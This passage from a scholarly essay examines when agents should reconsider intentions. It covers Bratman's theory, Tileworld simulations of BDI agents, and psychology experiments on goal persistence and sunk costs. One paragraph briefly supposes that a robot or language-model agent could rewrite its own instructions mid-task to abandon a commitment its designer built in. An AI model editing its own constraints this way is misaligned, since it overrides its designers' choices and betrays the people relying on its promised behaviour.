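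Cariani's main objection is to the idea that the agent is reasoning about its reasoning. Marc van Zee and Thomas Icard also described reconsideration this way in 2015, as did several papers by Schut and Wooldridge. In a demanding sense, the phrase refers to a part of the mind or program that specialises in questions about thinking, and he sees nothing of the kind in an agent that compares two numbers describing a grid. In a loose sense, it covers any way of controlling when one thinks, but then every rule for reconsidering counts, including the interval rule.

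He seems right about the label. But Russell and Wefald's formula still defines what a shortcut should approximate, and without it a designer could not tell that the distance rule stops too soon.

### Features that cost almost nothing to check

Cariani develops his proposal by asking what is wrong with the points rule. Suppose the agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 99 and is heading for a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole appears close by. The small hole would be enough to finish the task, but an agent following the points rule ignores it because it is worth less.

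To fix this, Cariani breaks desirability into features and lets the override use only those the agent already knows or can estimate with very little effort. An override that compared the overall desirability of the two options would save hardly any time, because working that out is most of what deliberation consists of. If the agent could see a hole's points only from within five steps, a more distant hole could trigger the override through some other feature but not through its points. A parent choosing between a state and a private school is often in this position, since much of what makes one school better takes a lot of effort to find out.

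The agent need not deliberate in terms of these features. Cariani suggests that it could deliberate with its real preferences and keep a simplified model of them for the override, much as some programs use a simple model to explain the output of an opaque machine-learning system. He also compares a new option only with the intention that answers the same question. The agent would compare a new hole with the hole it is heading for, but not with its plan to recharge its battery.

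Cariani did not simulate his rule, and he calls for a comparison with the others. The table of new holes shows two ways it can fail. The agent ignores the 9-point hole three steps away, which would earn it 3 points per step, because that hole is only 3 points better and 2 steps nearer, and neither difference exceeds its threshold. The agent also stops to think about a 1-point hole one step away because that hole is much nearer. The rule checks each feature separately, so it cannot combine two moderate advantages or weigh an advantage against a drawback.

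The second problem gets worse as the agent tracks more features. Suppose it tracks ten, and a typical new option has a one in ten chance of exceeding the threshold on each, independently of the others. About 65 per cent of new options would then trigger the override. The designer could raise the thresholds, but the agent would miss more options that are fairly good in several respects.

Cariani returns to the race to 100 points with a harder version, in which the agent is ten steps from a 3-point hole and a 1-point hole appears five steps away. If neither difference is large enough to trigger the override, he says, the designer can add the goal of reaching 100 as a feature. But both holes would bring the agent to 100, so a feature that recorded only whether a hole does so would not distinguish them. The designer would need something like "how soon this gets me to 100", and working that out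 is all the deliberation the agent has to do. The rule can be applied to any task, as Cariani wanted, but only after someone has chosen features that suit the task.

### Optimal reconsideration

Wooldridge and Simon Parsons proposed a standard for judging such rules. As restated in *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999), an agent is optimal if it deliberates when, and only when, doing so will change its intentions.

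This standard leaves out the time that deliberation takes. Suppose the new hole is worth 7 points and is five steps away, the same distance as the agent's present target. The agent would gain 1 point by switching, but deliberating would use up a step, which is worth 1.2 points. The definition still requires the agent to deliberate, while Bratman would class this as a case where deliberation is not worth it.

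In the position above, a new hole can be on any of 440 squares and have any of ten values, so one can calculate exactly what each policy would yield over all 4,400 possibilities. The table omits the interval and distance rules because they let the agent deliberate once about several new holes, so it would be unfair to count a separate deliberation for each hole.

| Policy | Times it reconsiders per 100 new holes | Net points per 100 new holes |
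| --- | --- | --- |
| Always reconsider | 100 | −57 |
| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 |
| Points rule | 10 | +9 |
| Feature rule | 15 | +18 |
| Wooldridge and Parsons's standard | 24 | +35 |
| Reconsider only when it is worth the time | 16 | +39 |

The feature rule earns twice as much as the points rule, but less than half of what perfect foresight would. The thresholds explain some of the shortfall. The best threshold would raise the points rule's total to 12, and the best pair of thresholds would raise the feature rule's total to 23. With that pair, the agent reconsiders for any nearer hole and never because of points.

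These figures describe one position and one target. They also depend on the assumption that deliberating takes a whole step, although here the agent only has to divide points by distance. Pollack and Ringuette observed that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is very simple. Deliberation would take longer in the full Tileworld, where the agent has to find routes around obstacles and choose its tiles. Cariani is more interested in tasks such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation or how to finish a script. An override would save far more effort in those tasks, but it would be much harder to say which easily checked features predict a better choice.

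A plan can also get worse when no better option has appeared. Parsons and colleagues describe a simulated robot named Milou that has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B of a food factory and take them to a laboratory. One program steers Milou, and another decides where it should go next. The steering program continually rates the adequacy of its current route from 0 to 1. When Milou finds the main door of room A closed, the rating falls to 0. The steering program finds another way in, through a cluttered corridor, but rates it at only 0.2. The other program then reconsiders and sends Milou to room B first. When Milou returns, the door is still closed and the rating drops again. This time there is nowhere else to go first, so Milou takes the corridor.

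By Wooldridge and Parsons's standard, the program was right to reconsider on the first occasion and wrong on the second, although the drop in the rating looked much the same both times. Parsons and colleagues had only a preliminary simulation, and acknowledged that the program choosing Milou's destinations could not recognise new opportunities, such as a shortcut through an open door. The points rule has the opposite weakness, because it would detect a better destination but not that the route to the current one had become harder.

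### What designers may build into a machine

A designer who picks a rule from a table like the last one judges it by its total. On Bratman's restricted two-tier view, a person may not rely only on such totals, because she must reconsider whenever a change is obviously worth the trouble. In his 1992 article, Bratman conjectures that a designer may drop this restriction. She can work out which policies come close enough to the best long-run results and build one of them in. That policy might include an exception for obvious cases, but only if the exception improves the results. If McClennen is right that resolute choice does better in some range of cases, she can build in resolute choice.

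Suppose a company runs a courier robot whose program its customers can read. They book it more often because the program never lets it abandon a delivery for a better-paid one, and over a year this earns more than any policy with exceptions. One afternoon a stranger offers ten times the usual fare, and the waiting customer would not mind a delay, but the robot continues its delivery. Smart's objection is that a human courier who had adopted the same policy to make money would have to explain to herself why she was now following it at a loss. The objection does not apply to the designer, who chose the policy for its earnings over the year and made no separate decision about that afternoon. Nor does it apply to the robot, if no part of its program evaluates whether continuing is justified.

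Designers have considered machines that assess their own policies for reconsidering. In a footnote to the 1988 paper, Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its override, raising the thresholds if it spends too much time on fruitless deliberation and lowering them if it misses too many opportunities. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to set its level of commitment as its surroundings changed. Parsons and colleagues mention a "tower of meta-controllers", in which each level adjusts the policy of the one below.

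Reflection of this kind does not by itself bring back Smart's objection. A robot that studies its record and changes a threshold is doing what its designer would do, and it judges the policy by the same long-run results. The objection applies only to an agent that requires each of its acts to be justified as well. The courier robot would become such an agent if it could also ask whether this afternoon's delivery was worth finishing and, if not, immediately rewrite its policy. It would then see that a policy it keeps for the sake of money is losing it money. If it rewrote the policy, customers who read the program would learn that they could put little trust in its promise never to abandon a delivery.

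The designer could let the robot revise its policy only at night, using the results of the whole year. Judged by those results, the policy still comes out best, so the robot can endorse it at night and cannot reopen it by day. The robot is then rather like Ulysses at the mast, who in Bratman's view is not governing himself when the sirens call. This lack of self-government matters to a person who wants to govern her own life, but a designer who wants only good results can accept it. McClennen and DeHelian denied that machines and reflective people need different standards. Their view is more convincing for a robot that can revise its policy by day, or for a language-model agent that can edit its own instructions in the middle of a task. Building the best long-run policy into such a machine is not enough, because the machine may remove it the first time that following it obviously loses money.

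## Simulations of how much commitment pays

To compare reconsideration policies, a designer needs to know how well each would perform over a long period in an environment like the one where the machine will work. The sums over 4,400 possible holes covered only one position and one target, so researchers have had agents play whole games in Tileworld.

Pollack and Ringuette reported the first runs in *Introducing the Tileworld* in 1990. They expected that the best way for an agent to control its reasoning would depend largely on its surroundings, and they began by testing the filter and override from IRMA. These early games were not a very good test. Pollack explains in a later paper published by NASA, *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, that the agent had only one kind of goal and earned the same score for a hole however it filled it. The agent therefore had very little to deliberate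 about, so a filter could save very little deliberation.

### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler game. Simari and Parsons later adopted the same simplifications in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*. The game has no tiles, and the agent knows where every hole is without spending time finding out. It plans a complete route to one hole at a time. The experimenter sets how long planning takes, and the world keeps changing while the agent stands still and plans.

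Kinny and Georgeff measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have got. They used five games for each data point. They tested a cautious agent, a bold agent, and one that made a new plan after every four steps.

Suppose a hole is ten steps away and nothing changes while the agent travels to it. The table gives the total time each agent needs to reach the hole, counting one unit of time per step.

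| Time to make a plan | Replans after every step | Replans after every four steps | Replans only at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 50 | 22 | 14 |

In Kinny and Georgeff's games, the bold agent did best when planning took a long time. If a plan takes four units of time to make, the cautious agent needs more than three times as long as the bold one to reach a hole, and the hole may be gone before it arrives. When planning was quick, the cautious agent caught up in worlds that changed fast, where a bold agent often wastes steps. If the target disappears three steps into a ten-step plan, the bold agent walks the other seven steps to an empty square, while the cautious agent turns round at once.

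### A bold agent that notices change

Kinny and Georgeff also tried bold agents that replanned early in response to particular events. A bold agent that replanned when its target vanished beat the more cautious agents at every rate of change. It did better still if it also replanned when a hole appeared nearer than its target. Replanning whenever any new hole appeared was usually worse than ignoring change altogether. Summaries of the experiment often leave out these results, which wrongly suggests that an agent in a fast-changing world has to reconsider all the time.

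So the cautious agent caught up with the bold one in fast-changing worlds largely because it noticed when its target was gone, and an agent can notice that without replanning after every step. The plain bold agent was rigid in much the same way as the blindly committed shopper after the bakery fire. With the first trigger, it behaves more like the single-minded shopper. Bratman's argument for stability does not recommend that an agent ignore the loss of its target.

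Replanning at every new hole does poorly because a new hole is usually no nearer than the agent's current target. Suppose an agent is in the middle of a 21-by-21 grid and its target is five steps away. Only 80 of the other 440 squares are nearer, so about 18 per cent of new holes would be nearer than the target. When the target is two steps away, only 8 squares are nearer, or about 2 per cent. If all holes are worth the same, most stops to replan are therefore unnecessary, and the unnecessary share grows as the agent approaches its target.

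These triggers had two advantages that they would often lack in other settings. The agent always knew where every hole was, so it could detect them without extra work. Distance is also a large part of a hole's appeal, so the agent could nearly predict the result of deliberation from the appearance of a nearer hole. The theatre-goer could not do the same from any single fact about the string quartet. Each data point comes from only five games, so small differences between the agents are less reliable than large ones.

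### Pollack's replication

Pollack wanted to know whether commitment would still be useful in a richer game. In her enlarged Tileworld, the agent carries tiles, burns fuel faster the more it carries, and has to refuel at a station. It can also stockpile tiles at particular places, and it earns more for filling a hole if the tiles match the hole's shape. It can therefore choose between different kinds of goal, and between better and worse ways of reaching the same one.

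Pollack varied the strength of the agent's commitment (14 levels) and the rate of change in the world (11 levels). The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its options before finishing its plan. The least committed agent stopped whenever it perceived a change to consider whether the change mattered. She ran 51 trials for each combination, or 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent needs to move one square. She had run tests beforehand to find out how long the trials had to be, and how many she needed, for the average score to stabilize.

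More committed agents tended to be more effective. When Pollack plotted all 14 levels, some of the lines crossed, but the trend remained clear. The table compares the most and the least committed agents. The *t* value is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard error of that difference, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | *t* | Statistically significant? |
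| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | No |
| 3 | 3.1 | Yes |
| 5 | 3.1 | Yes |
| 7 | 4.1 | Yes |
| 10 | 5.7 | Yes |
| 15 | 6.7 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.0 | Yes |
| 30 | 4.9 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 50 | 2.3 | Yes |
| 60 | 0.7 | No |

The committed agent scored higher on average at every rate. The largest gap was roughly 0.1 on the effectiveness scale, which Pollack calls "not enormous", but it was large compared with the chance variation between trials. With 51 trials for each agent, a *t* of 7.0 means the two averages differed by about 1.4 times the usual spread between trials. At a rate of 1, they differed by only about a fifth of that spread.

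The result was not significant at either extreme. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because an agent could sometimes complete every task it met. In the fastest world, both agents scored so badly that neither could do much better than the other.

Pollack attributes the peak to two opposing effects. In a slow world the agent meets few new options, so a filter saves it little reasoning, and it usually has time to reason anyway. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to ignore and less time to spare, so commitment becomes more valuable. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the tasks it meets, so missing a good one because of commitment matters more.

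For this explanation to work, the losses from missed opportunities must eventually grow faster than the savings. Suppose there are *n* new options in some period, and that ignoring each one saves 3 points' worth of time but loses 0.1*n* points in missed opportunities. The net benefit is then 3*n* − 0.1*n*². It is 20 when *n* is 10, peaks at 22.5 when *n* is 15, and falls to 0 when *n* is 30. If the loss per option were the same whatever the value of *n*, either the benefit would keep rising as *n* grew or commitment would never help.

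Pollack did not measure the two influences separately, and the fall after the peak may have a simpler cause. If both agents score close to zero in very fast worlds, the gap between them has to shrink even if missed opportunities play no part. The ratio of their scores could help separate the two explanations. If the committed agent still scored, say, a third more than the other agent at high speeds, missed opportunities would probably not be the main reason for the narrowing gap. If its percentage lead shrank too, Pollack's explanation would look more plausible.

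She also found that, beyond a certain point, making the agent more committed no longer improved its results, and making it less committed no longer worsened them. One would expect this of an override with a threshold. If holes are worth between 1 and 10 points, no new hole can be more than 9 points better than the current one, so a threshold of 90 has the same effect as a threshold of 9. A designer therefore has to get commitment roughly right, but doesn't need to set it precisely at either end of the scale.

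### An agent that sets its own level of commitment

In Pollack's games, the designer fixed the agent's level of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge compared a bold agent and a cautious agent with an adaptive one, which used their distance rule after each step to decide whether to reconsider. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each on a 20-by-20 grid, with planning taking 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps.

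In their games, "dynamism" was the number of ticks of the world's clock per agent step, and it ranged from 1 to 80. A hole lasted between 240 and 960 ticks, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 ticks. At a dynamism of 1, an average hole therefore lasted 600 of the agent's steps. At 28, it lasted about 21 steps, and a new one appeared about every five steps. At 80, it lasted seven or eight steps, on a grid where two squares chosen at random were about nine steps apart.

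When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one in worlds that changed slowly, but the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate of change. As planning became slower, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell most, and the adaptive agent's approached the bold agent's. At a planning time of 4, the two were about equally effective, but the adaptive agent took far fewer steps. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that it was still the better agent. That is true if moving uses fuel or wears out a motor, but their measure of effectiveness doesn't penalize steps.

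The bold agent's lead in slowly changing worlds is odd. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that one should stick to a plan if the world is unlikely to change. But if planning takes no time and nothing has changed, a cautious agent should arrive at the same plan again and lose nothing. The lead may come from a detail of the program, so it is weak evidence that commitment is useful in itself.

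Pollack found no rate of change at which commitment did harm, whereas Schut and Wooldridge did. The two results are compatible because Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent overtook the bold one when planning took no time, so commitment saved no time to make up for the opportunities it missed. Their bold agent also never replanned before the end of its plan, the same weakness that Kinny and Georgeff's plain bold agent had. Pollack's peak at 20 and Schut and Wooldridge's crossover at 28 cannot be compared directly because the two studies used different scales for the rate of change.

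Schut and Wooldridge also measured the adaptive agent's commitment. If it carried out *k* steps of an *n*-step plan before replanning, its commitment was (*k* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1), which is 0 for a cautious agent and 1 for a bold one. An agent that replans after three steps of a five-step plan scores 0.5. Commitment fell as the world changed faster.

Commitment also fell as planning became slower. This is more surprising, because the usual argument is that an agent should reconsider less often when reconsidering takes longer. Their explanation is that more can happen in the world during a long planning period, so the agent does well to replan sooner. This has some merit, but the distance rule would produce the same pattern whether or not replanning sooner was wise. The rule includes the number of new holes the agent expects, which rises while it plans, but omits the time the agent would lose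 by planning again. Russell and Wefald's formula, which the rule is meant to approximate, subtracts that time. The fall in commitment therefore shows how the rule behaves, and an agent that used the full formula might have become more committed.

### Committed agents and optimal policies

All these experiments compare one shortcut with another. Simari and Parsons wanted to know how far a BDI agent falls short of the best possible play. They described Tileworld as a Markov decision process, a model that lists every state the world can be in, the agent's possible actions, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. A solution to the model is a policy, which gives an action for every state. An agent with a policy does all its reasoning before the game begins and then looks up each action as it plays, so it never has to decide whether to reconsider.

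The difficulty is the number of states. On an *n*-by-*n* grid the agent can be on any of *n*² squares, and each square either has a hole or does not, so there are *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states.

| Grid | Number of states |
| --- | --- |
| 3 by 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 by 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 by 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 7 by 7 | about 10^16 |
| 20 by 20 | about 10^123 |

Simari and Parsons reported that an exact solution was feasible only for grids of up to four or five squares a side. For larger grids they used approximations. One kind of agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another considered a moving window of 7 by 7 squares, built from four overlapping 4-by-4 grids, and followed the solution for whichever small grid had the best expected result.

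Simari and Parsons compared these agents with Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive BDI agent, with 20 runs for each rate of change. On a 7-by-7 grid, the best approximation, which considered the three nearest holes, beat the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could plan in no time. Telling the agents how crowded the area around each hole was seemed to make them perform slightly worse, which the researchers had not expected. But on a 20-by-20 grid, a BDI agent that needed two time steps to plan did far better than the approximations in slow worlds and never did worse than them. When the world changed very quickly, the agents performed about equally, because the BDI agent lost time planning and most holes vanished before any agent could reach them.

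In a later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons also conclude that optimal policies do better in small worlds but not in large ones that nobody can solve exactly. This fits the argument from limited deliberation, since an agent that can work everything out beforehand resembles Ferrero's frictionless deliberators.

It is less clear how much of either result is due to commitment. In the small world, a policy can take account of what happens after the next hole. If two holes are equally near and one is close to several others, the policy favours that one, while the BDI agent, which always goes to the nearest hole, has no reason to prefer it. The policy may therefore have won by choosing better targets. In the large world, the BDI agent could see all 400 squares, while its rival's window covered at most 49. An agent that could see eight times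 as much of the board would probably win however often it changed its target. Simari and Parsons describe this work as preliminary and their approximations as somewhat crude.

Intentions and policies also differ less than the contest suggests. Simari and Parsons, in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, show how to turn a set of intentions into a policy and vice versa. An agent that follows an optimal policy may walk towards one hole for ten steps, and an observer could describe it as intending to reach that hole. But it keeps going only because the policy prescribes another step in the same direction in each new state. Van Zee and Icard have since built a Tileworld that is a Markov decision process and used it to test strategies for deciding when to reconsider.

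### What the Tileworld leaves out

Steve Hanks, who discussed such test beds with Pollack and Paul Cohen in *AI Magazine* 14(4) (1993), did not consider the early Tileworld agents significant progress in themselves, because their surroundings were extremely simple. Pollack accepts that the world is highly artificial. She gave up realism, at least in the short run, so that she could change one feature at a time and see what difference it made. This seems reasonable for studying whether commitment becomes more useful as planning gets slower, for example. But it is a poor way to determine how much commitment an agent should have elsewhere, since the best level for a grid can't be expected to suit a hospital or a household.

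In every version except Pollack's richer one, the experimenter also chose how long planning took and made it the same for every plan. These choices largely determine which agent does best. The cautious agent can lead when planning takes no time, but it falls far behind when planning takes four steps. To apply the results to a real machine, a designer would have to measure how long the machine takes to reconsider, which will vary from one question to the next.

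Bratman's agents differ from these in other ways. In the simplified game, the agent has one intention at a time and a complete route. Nothing else depends on that intention, so when the agent drops it, there is no booked van to cancel and no other plan to repair, whereas the carpenter on her third morning has more to lose. The simulated agent also has perfect knowledge. An agent without it would have to go and look to find out whether its target was still there, so the most useful trigger in Kinny and Georgeff's experiment would take effort to detect.

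The agent also plays alone, so the games measure the benefits of saving time but not those of coordination. If other players had to commit their own time based on an agent's plans, they might stop working with one that left for every nearer hole. The best trigger for a lone agent could then be too sensitive for one with partners, though partners would hardly object if it gave up on a hole that had vanished.

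## Experiments on how people keep and drop goals

A programmer can set how committed a simulated agent will be, but psychologists have to infer a person's commitment from behaviour. Someone who keeps walking towards a restaurant may have committed to eating there, but she may also like it best, be going there out of habit, or find it too much trouble to turn round. An experiment on commitment has to separate these explanations.

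### Two equal restaurants

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, asked 50 students to steer a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. Both restaurants were equally far from the start, about ten steps on average. Random drift occasionally pushed the figure into a neighbouring square. In the tenth and last trial, the program instead pushed the figure on purpose. As soon as it moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed it one square the opposite way, which left the first restaurant two steps further away than the second.

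Of the 50 students, 35 went to the first restaurant anyway. A Markov decision process based only on reward switched in all 50 simulations. The restaurants were worth the same and the maps changed from trial to trial, so preference and habit are poor explanations of the students' choice. In a preregistered replication with 50 new participants, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, found that 56 per cent persisted in the last trial. Carelessness is a poor explanation too, because these participants had ended up at the worse target in only 1.8 per cent of the earlier trials.

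However, a weakness of the last trial is that some students may have persisted by mistake. A student who has just pressed the right arrow may press it again before she notices the drift. That single press returns the figure to the middle, where both restaurants are equally near, so she loses nothing more by going on to the first.

The 2023 study includes another test that is harder to explain in this way. Barriers on the grid formed a crossroads with two paths of equal length. One path led to a single restaurant, while the other kept both within reach. A reward-maximiser would have no preference between them. Twenty students who came to the crossroads after four steps took the single-restaurant path about 86 per cent of the time. In an online repetition with 31 people, the figure was 64 per cent. When the crossroads came at the very start, those 31 people took that path only 34 per cent of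 the time, so they preferred to keep both restaurants available before they had time to decide. When the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths kept both options open, another 30 people showed no preference, which rules out the layout of the barriers as the cause.

In a third game, 20 students ate dots as in Pac-Man. Two dots were always on the screen, and a new one appeared whenever the student ate one. When the leftover dot and the new dot were equally near, students chose the leftover one about 57 per cent of the time and set off towards it about 50 milliseconds sooner. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that people had already planned two moves ahead. But students had also had longer to look at the leftover dot, and familiarity might produce a difference this small.

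### Keeping a goal in company

The 2025 study varied who else was present, with 50 participants in each condition. The researchers told participants who shared a screen with another player that their tasks were independent and that both players could go to the same target.

| Who else was there | Persisted in the last trial | Average extra steps in that trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 56% | 1.24 |
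| Someone reading a book in the same room | 86% | 1.88 |
| A program that participants took for a person | 88% | 1.88 |
| Another participant | 92% | 2.48 |

The person with the book did not watch the screen. Participants in that room did as well in the first nine trials as those who were alone, so the other person does not seem to have distracted them. The result fits Bratman's argument from coordination better than his argument from limited time, because a silent reader does not make it harder to work out a new route. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people learn to be predictable for the sake of others and then carry the habit into tasks that concern nobody else.

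The comparison depends heavily on the 56 per cent, which came from a separate group. If the true figure for people on their own is closer to the first study's 70 per cent, the effect of the reader falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the effect of another player remains clear.

In *The development of commitment* (2025), Zhai, Cheng and colleagues tested 50 five- and six-year-olds. They reported that the six-year-olds kept to a future goal when a better opportunity appeared, but the five-year-olds did not. Children can form joint commitments with a partner from about age three, so commitment to one's own goals may grow out of commitment to other people. However, the tasks differ so much that the ages are hard to compare.

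### Filling a net

People who persisted in the grid experiment lost only a couple of steps. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) used a game in which persisting could lose them much more. (The first author is the psychologist Eleanor Holton, not Richard Holton, the philosopher who wrote about resolutions.) Players earn 25 pence for filling a net with crab, octopus or fish. Each turn offers them some of each kind, and the amounts drift and sometimes jump or collapse. The net holds only one kind at a time, so a player who switches must first throw away her catch.

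Suppose a net holds 40 units and a player has collected 12 of crab. The crab offer then falls to 4 a turn and the octopus offer rises to 8. If the offers stayed there, she would need seven more turns to finish with crab but only five to start again with octopus. The 12 units count because they shorten the work that remains, like the carpenter's two days of work on the table. She makes a mistake only if she gives them more weight than that.

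To measure such mistakes, the researchers built a model that simulates many possible futures for the offers and picks the kind that fills the net soonest on average. For each player, they estimated how many turns a switch had to save before the player was as likely to switch as to stay. Thirty people played 300 turns in a brain scanner. The program shuffled the positions of the three kinds on the screen every turn, so nobody could persist just by pressing the same button. The players' choices fit this model better than any of three simpler rules, but all 30 held on too long, and they became more reluctant to switch as the net filled.

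A player might have reason to switch because crab had become scarce or because octopus had become plentiful. Both reasons influenced players less as the net filled, but the second weakened more. In this respect, people were a little like Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent that replans when its target vanishes and otherwise ignores new holes.

Attention may explain part of this. In a later session, the three creatures appeared for half a second before each turn, and players clicked where they remembered seeing them. Players remembered the position of the creature they were collecting more accurately than the positions of the others. Their accuracy for that creature improved the longer they pursued it, while their accuracy for the others stayed the same. Players with a larger gap in accuracy also tended to stay with a goal longer (correlation 0.50, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.73).

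The scans showed that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, rose between decisions as the net filled, and rose more in people who persisted more. To test whether the region contributes to persistence, Holton and colleagues gave the game to 23 patients with brain damage. The four with damage there persisted less than both the other patients and healthy people of the same age. A separate search of the whole brain identified the same four patients and one more. Those five needed 0.76 fewer turns per net than the other patients but were not reliably faster than the healthy group. The paper's claim of a "performance benefit" therefore holds only in comparison with other people with brain damage, and it is based on five patients in a study that was not preregistered.

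The standard is also rather strict, because the model uses the exact odds that an offer will leap or collapse, whereas players had about twenty minutes of practice. A player who underestimated how long a plentiful supply of octopus would last had a reason to stay with crab.

### Progress that nobody loses

*Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) tested whether people still persist with a goal when they can leave it without losing their progress. In its card game, players collect sets of seven tokens showing cats, hats or cars, and each complete set earns 10 points. Players can switch between sets whenever they like and keep every token. Every 30 rounds, a different kind of token becomes the easiest to get. For example, a cat card might yield a token 80 per cent of the time while the others do so only 20 per cent of the time.

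A player might have five hats when cats become easy. Each further hat would then take her five rounds on average, but only 1.25 once hats are easy again. Unless the game is nearly over, she should collect cats and come back to the hats later. But in experiments with 44 and 50 people, when the easy set and the most advanced set were different, players chose the most advanced one more often in every condition.

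Impatience could justify some of these choices. With six hats, the player can expect to finish the set in five rounds, whereas a new set of cats would take nearly nine, so she gets her points sooner by staying. With five hats, she can expect to need ten rounds, so impatience no longer justifies staying. Aenugu and O’Doherty compared players with a simulated agent that always pursues the set it expects to finish soonest, and players still chose the easy set less often than the agent did. Players were not told which set was easy, but the difference remained in the second half of each block, when they had had time to find out.

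The researchers explain the results by "momentum". Progress makes a person value a goal more, and the added value remains after the conditions that made progress quick have ended. This explanation is a problem for Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that intention is a mental state distinct from desire. If momentum is the explanation, people persist because they want the goal more, and they need not have settled any question about what to do. Sinhababu could accept that and add that desire directs attention, which would explain why players remembered where their own creature was. A reward-maximiser with no attachment to what it was just doing is a poor model of people, but Sinhababu never described people that way.

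The choices at the crossroads are harder to explain by desire alone. A student who has come to want one restaurant more still has no reason to take the path that leads only there, since the other path gets her there just as quickly. Taking it rules out the other restaurant, as we would expect if she had already decided. This is the best evidence in these studies for a state that does more than desire, though the effect was much weaker when the experiment was repeated online.

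### Money already spent

The best-known research on persistence concerns sunk costs. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported a field experiment in which randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets received a discount. Buyers who paid full price went to more plays in the following months.

The economist Richard Thaler predicted similar behaviour in several everyday situations but did not test it. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a study whose design reviewers approved before data collection, presented some of these situations to participants. More people said they would go through a snowstorm to a match if they had bought the ticket than if it had been a gift. But a large majority said they would stop playing tennis after an elbow injury, even with a $300 club membership. People also agreed that they would keep painful shoes longer if the shoes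 were expensive, but not that they would try to wear them more. A past payment thus seems to have less influence when carrying on would be painful. Participants only imagined these situations, and people may act differently in real ones.

Such studies provide limited evidence about intentions. The person who bought a ticket and the person who received one as a gift both plan to go to the match, so a difference between them measures the effect of paying, not how firmly either holds to the plan. Dislike of waste could produce the same effect in someone with no plan. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* gives the example of Mary, who buys a single ticket to an amusement park because she expects to go once. When friends later invite her again, a second ticket feels wasteful because she could have bought a season pass for slightly more. She had never intended to go back, so she has no earlier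 commitment to keep or drop.

*Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* separates decisions about using something already bought, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about continuing a project, such as the supersonic airliner Concorde. When an aircraft is half built, the work already done can be a good reason to continue.

### If-then plans

People also have the opposite problem of not doing what they still intend to do. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that they form "implementation intentions", plans of the form "if situation Y arises, I will do Z", which fill gaps in a partial plan. In one of his studies with Veronika Brandstätter, described by Cheng and colleagues, people listed in early December the projects they wanted to complete over Christmas. The researchers told some of them to plan in more detail, and those people completed more of their projects.

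Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran later combined 94 studies with over 8,000 participants. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* reports their average effect as 0.65 standard deviations, which would put a typical person with an if-then plan ahead of about 74 per cent of people without one. Most of the comparison groups had also formed an intention to reach the goal, so a difference in what people wanted is unlikely to explain the effect. The proposed mechanism is that the plan makes a person quicker to notice the situation and links it to the action, rather like a habit formed on purpose.

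Other estimates are mostly smaller. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* compares results for self-reported and measured health behaviour. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* gathers earlier estimates for diet, which also cover looser kinds of planning. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* pools studies of children.

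| What the studies covered | Average effect, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| All kinds of goal, 94 studies | 0.65 |
| Health behaviour, by people's own report | 0.19 to 0.77 |
| Health behaviour, by objective measurement | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| Healthy diet, three successive meta-analyses | 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26 |
| The last of these, corrected for publication bias | 0.12 |
| Children | 0.31 |
| Children, without small studies that had unusually large effects | 0.18 |
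| Children, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.52 |

An effect of 0.12 would put the typical planner ahead of only 55 per cent of non-planners. *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* reports two randomised trials in which combining planning with mental imagery did not make people more active. If-then plans probably do help, but their effect is likely to be smaller than 0.65, especially for diet or exercise.

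If-then plans seem best suited to people like Schwenkler's writer, who never gives up his decision to finish a section but drifts through the morning without carrying it out. For him, "when I have got my coffee, I will open the draft" might be enough. Most goals in this research are ones people would be glad to achieve, so a higher completion rate is a good result. But it does not show whether someone with such a plan would be slower to notice that her goal was no longer worth pursuing.

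### Error or good habit?

Over-persistence in the 2023 grid experiment looks like a side effect of a good habit. In the first nine trials, the 50 students met 450 random drifts, and only 14 of these left the original restaurant further away than the other. If carrying on lost two steps in each of those 14 cases, a student who ignored every drift would lose an average of about a sixteenth of a step per drift. Checking the map again would be worthwhile only if it took less effort than that. On the two-tier view, ignoring drifts was therefore reasonable, and the experimenters had arranged the last trial to be an exception.

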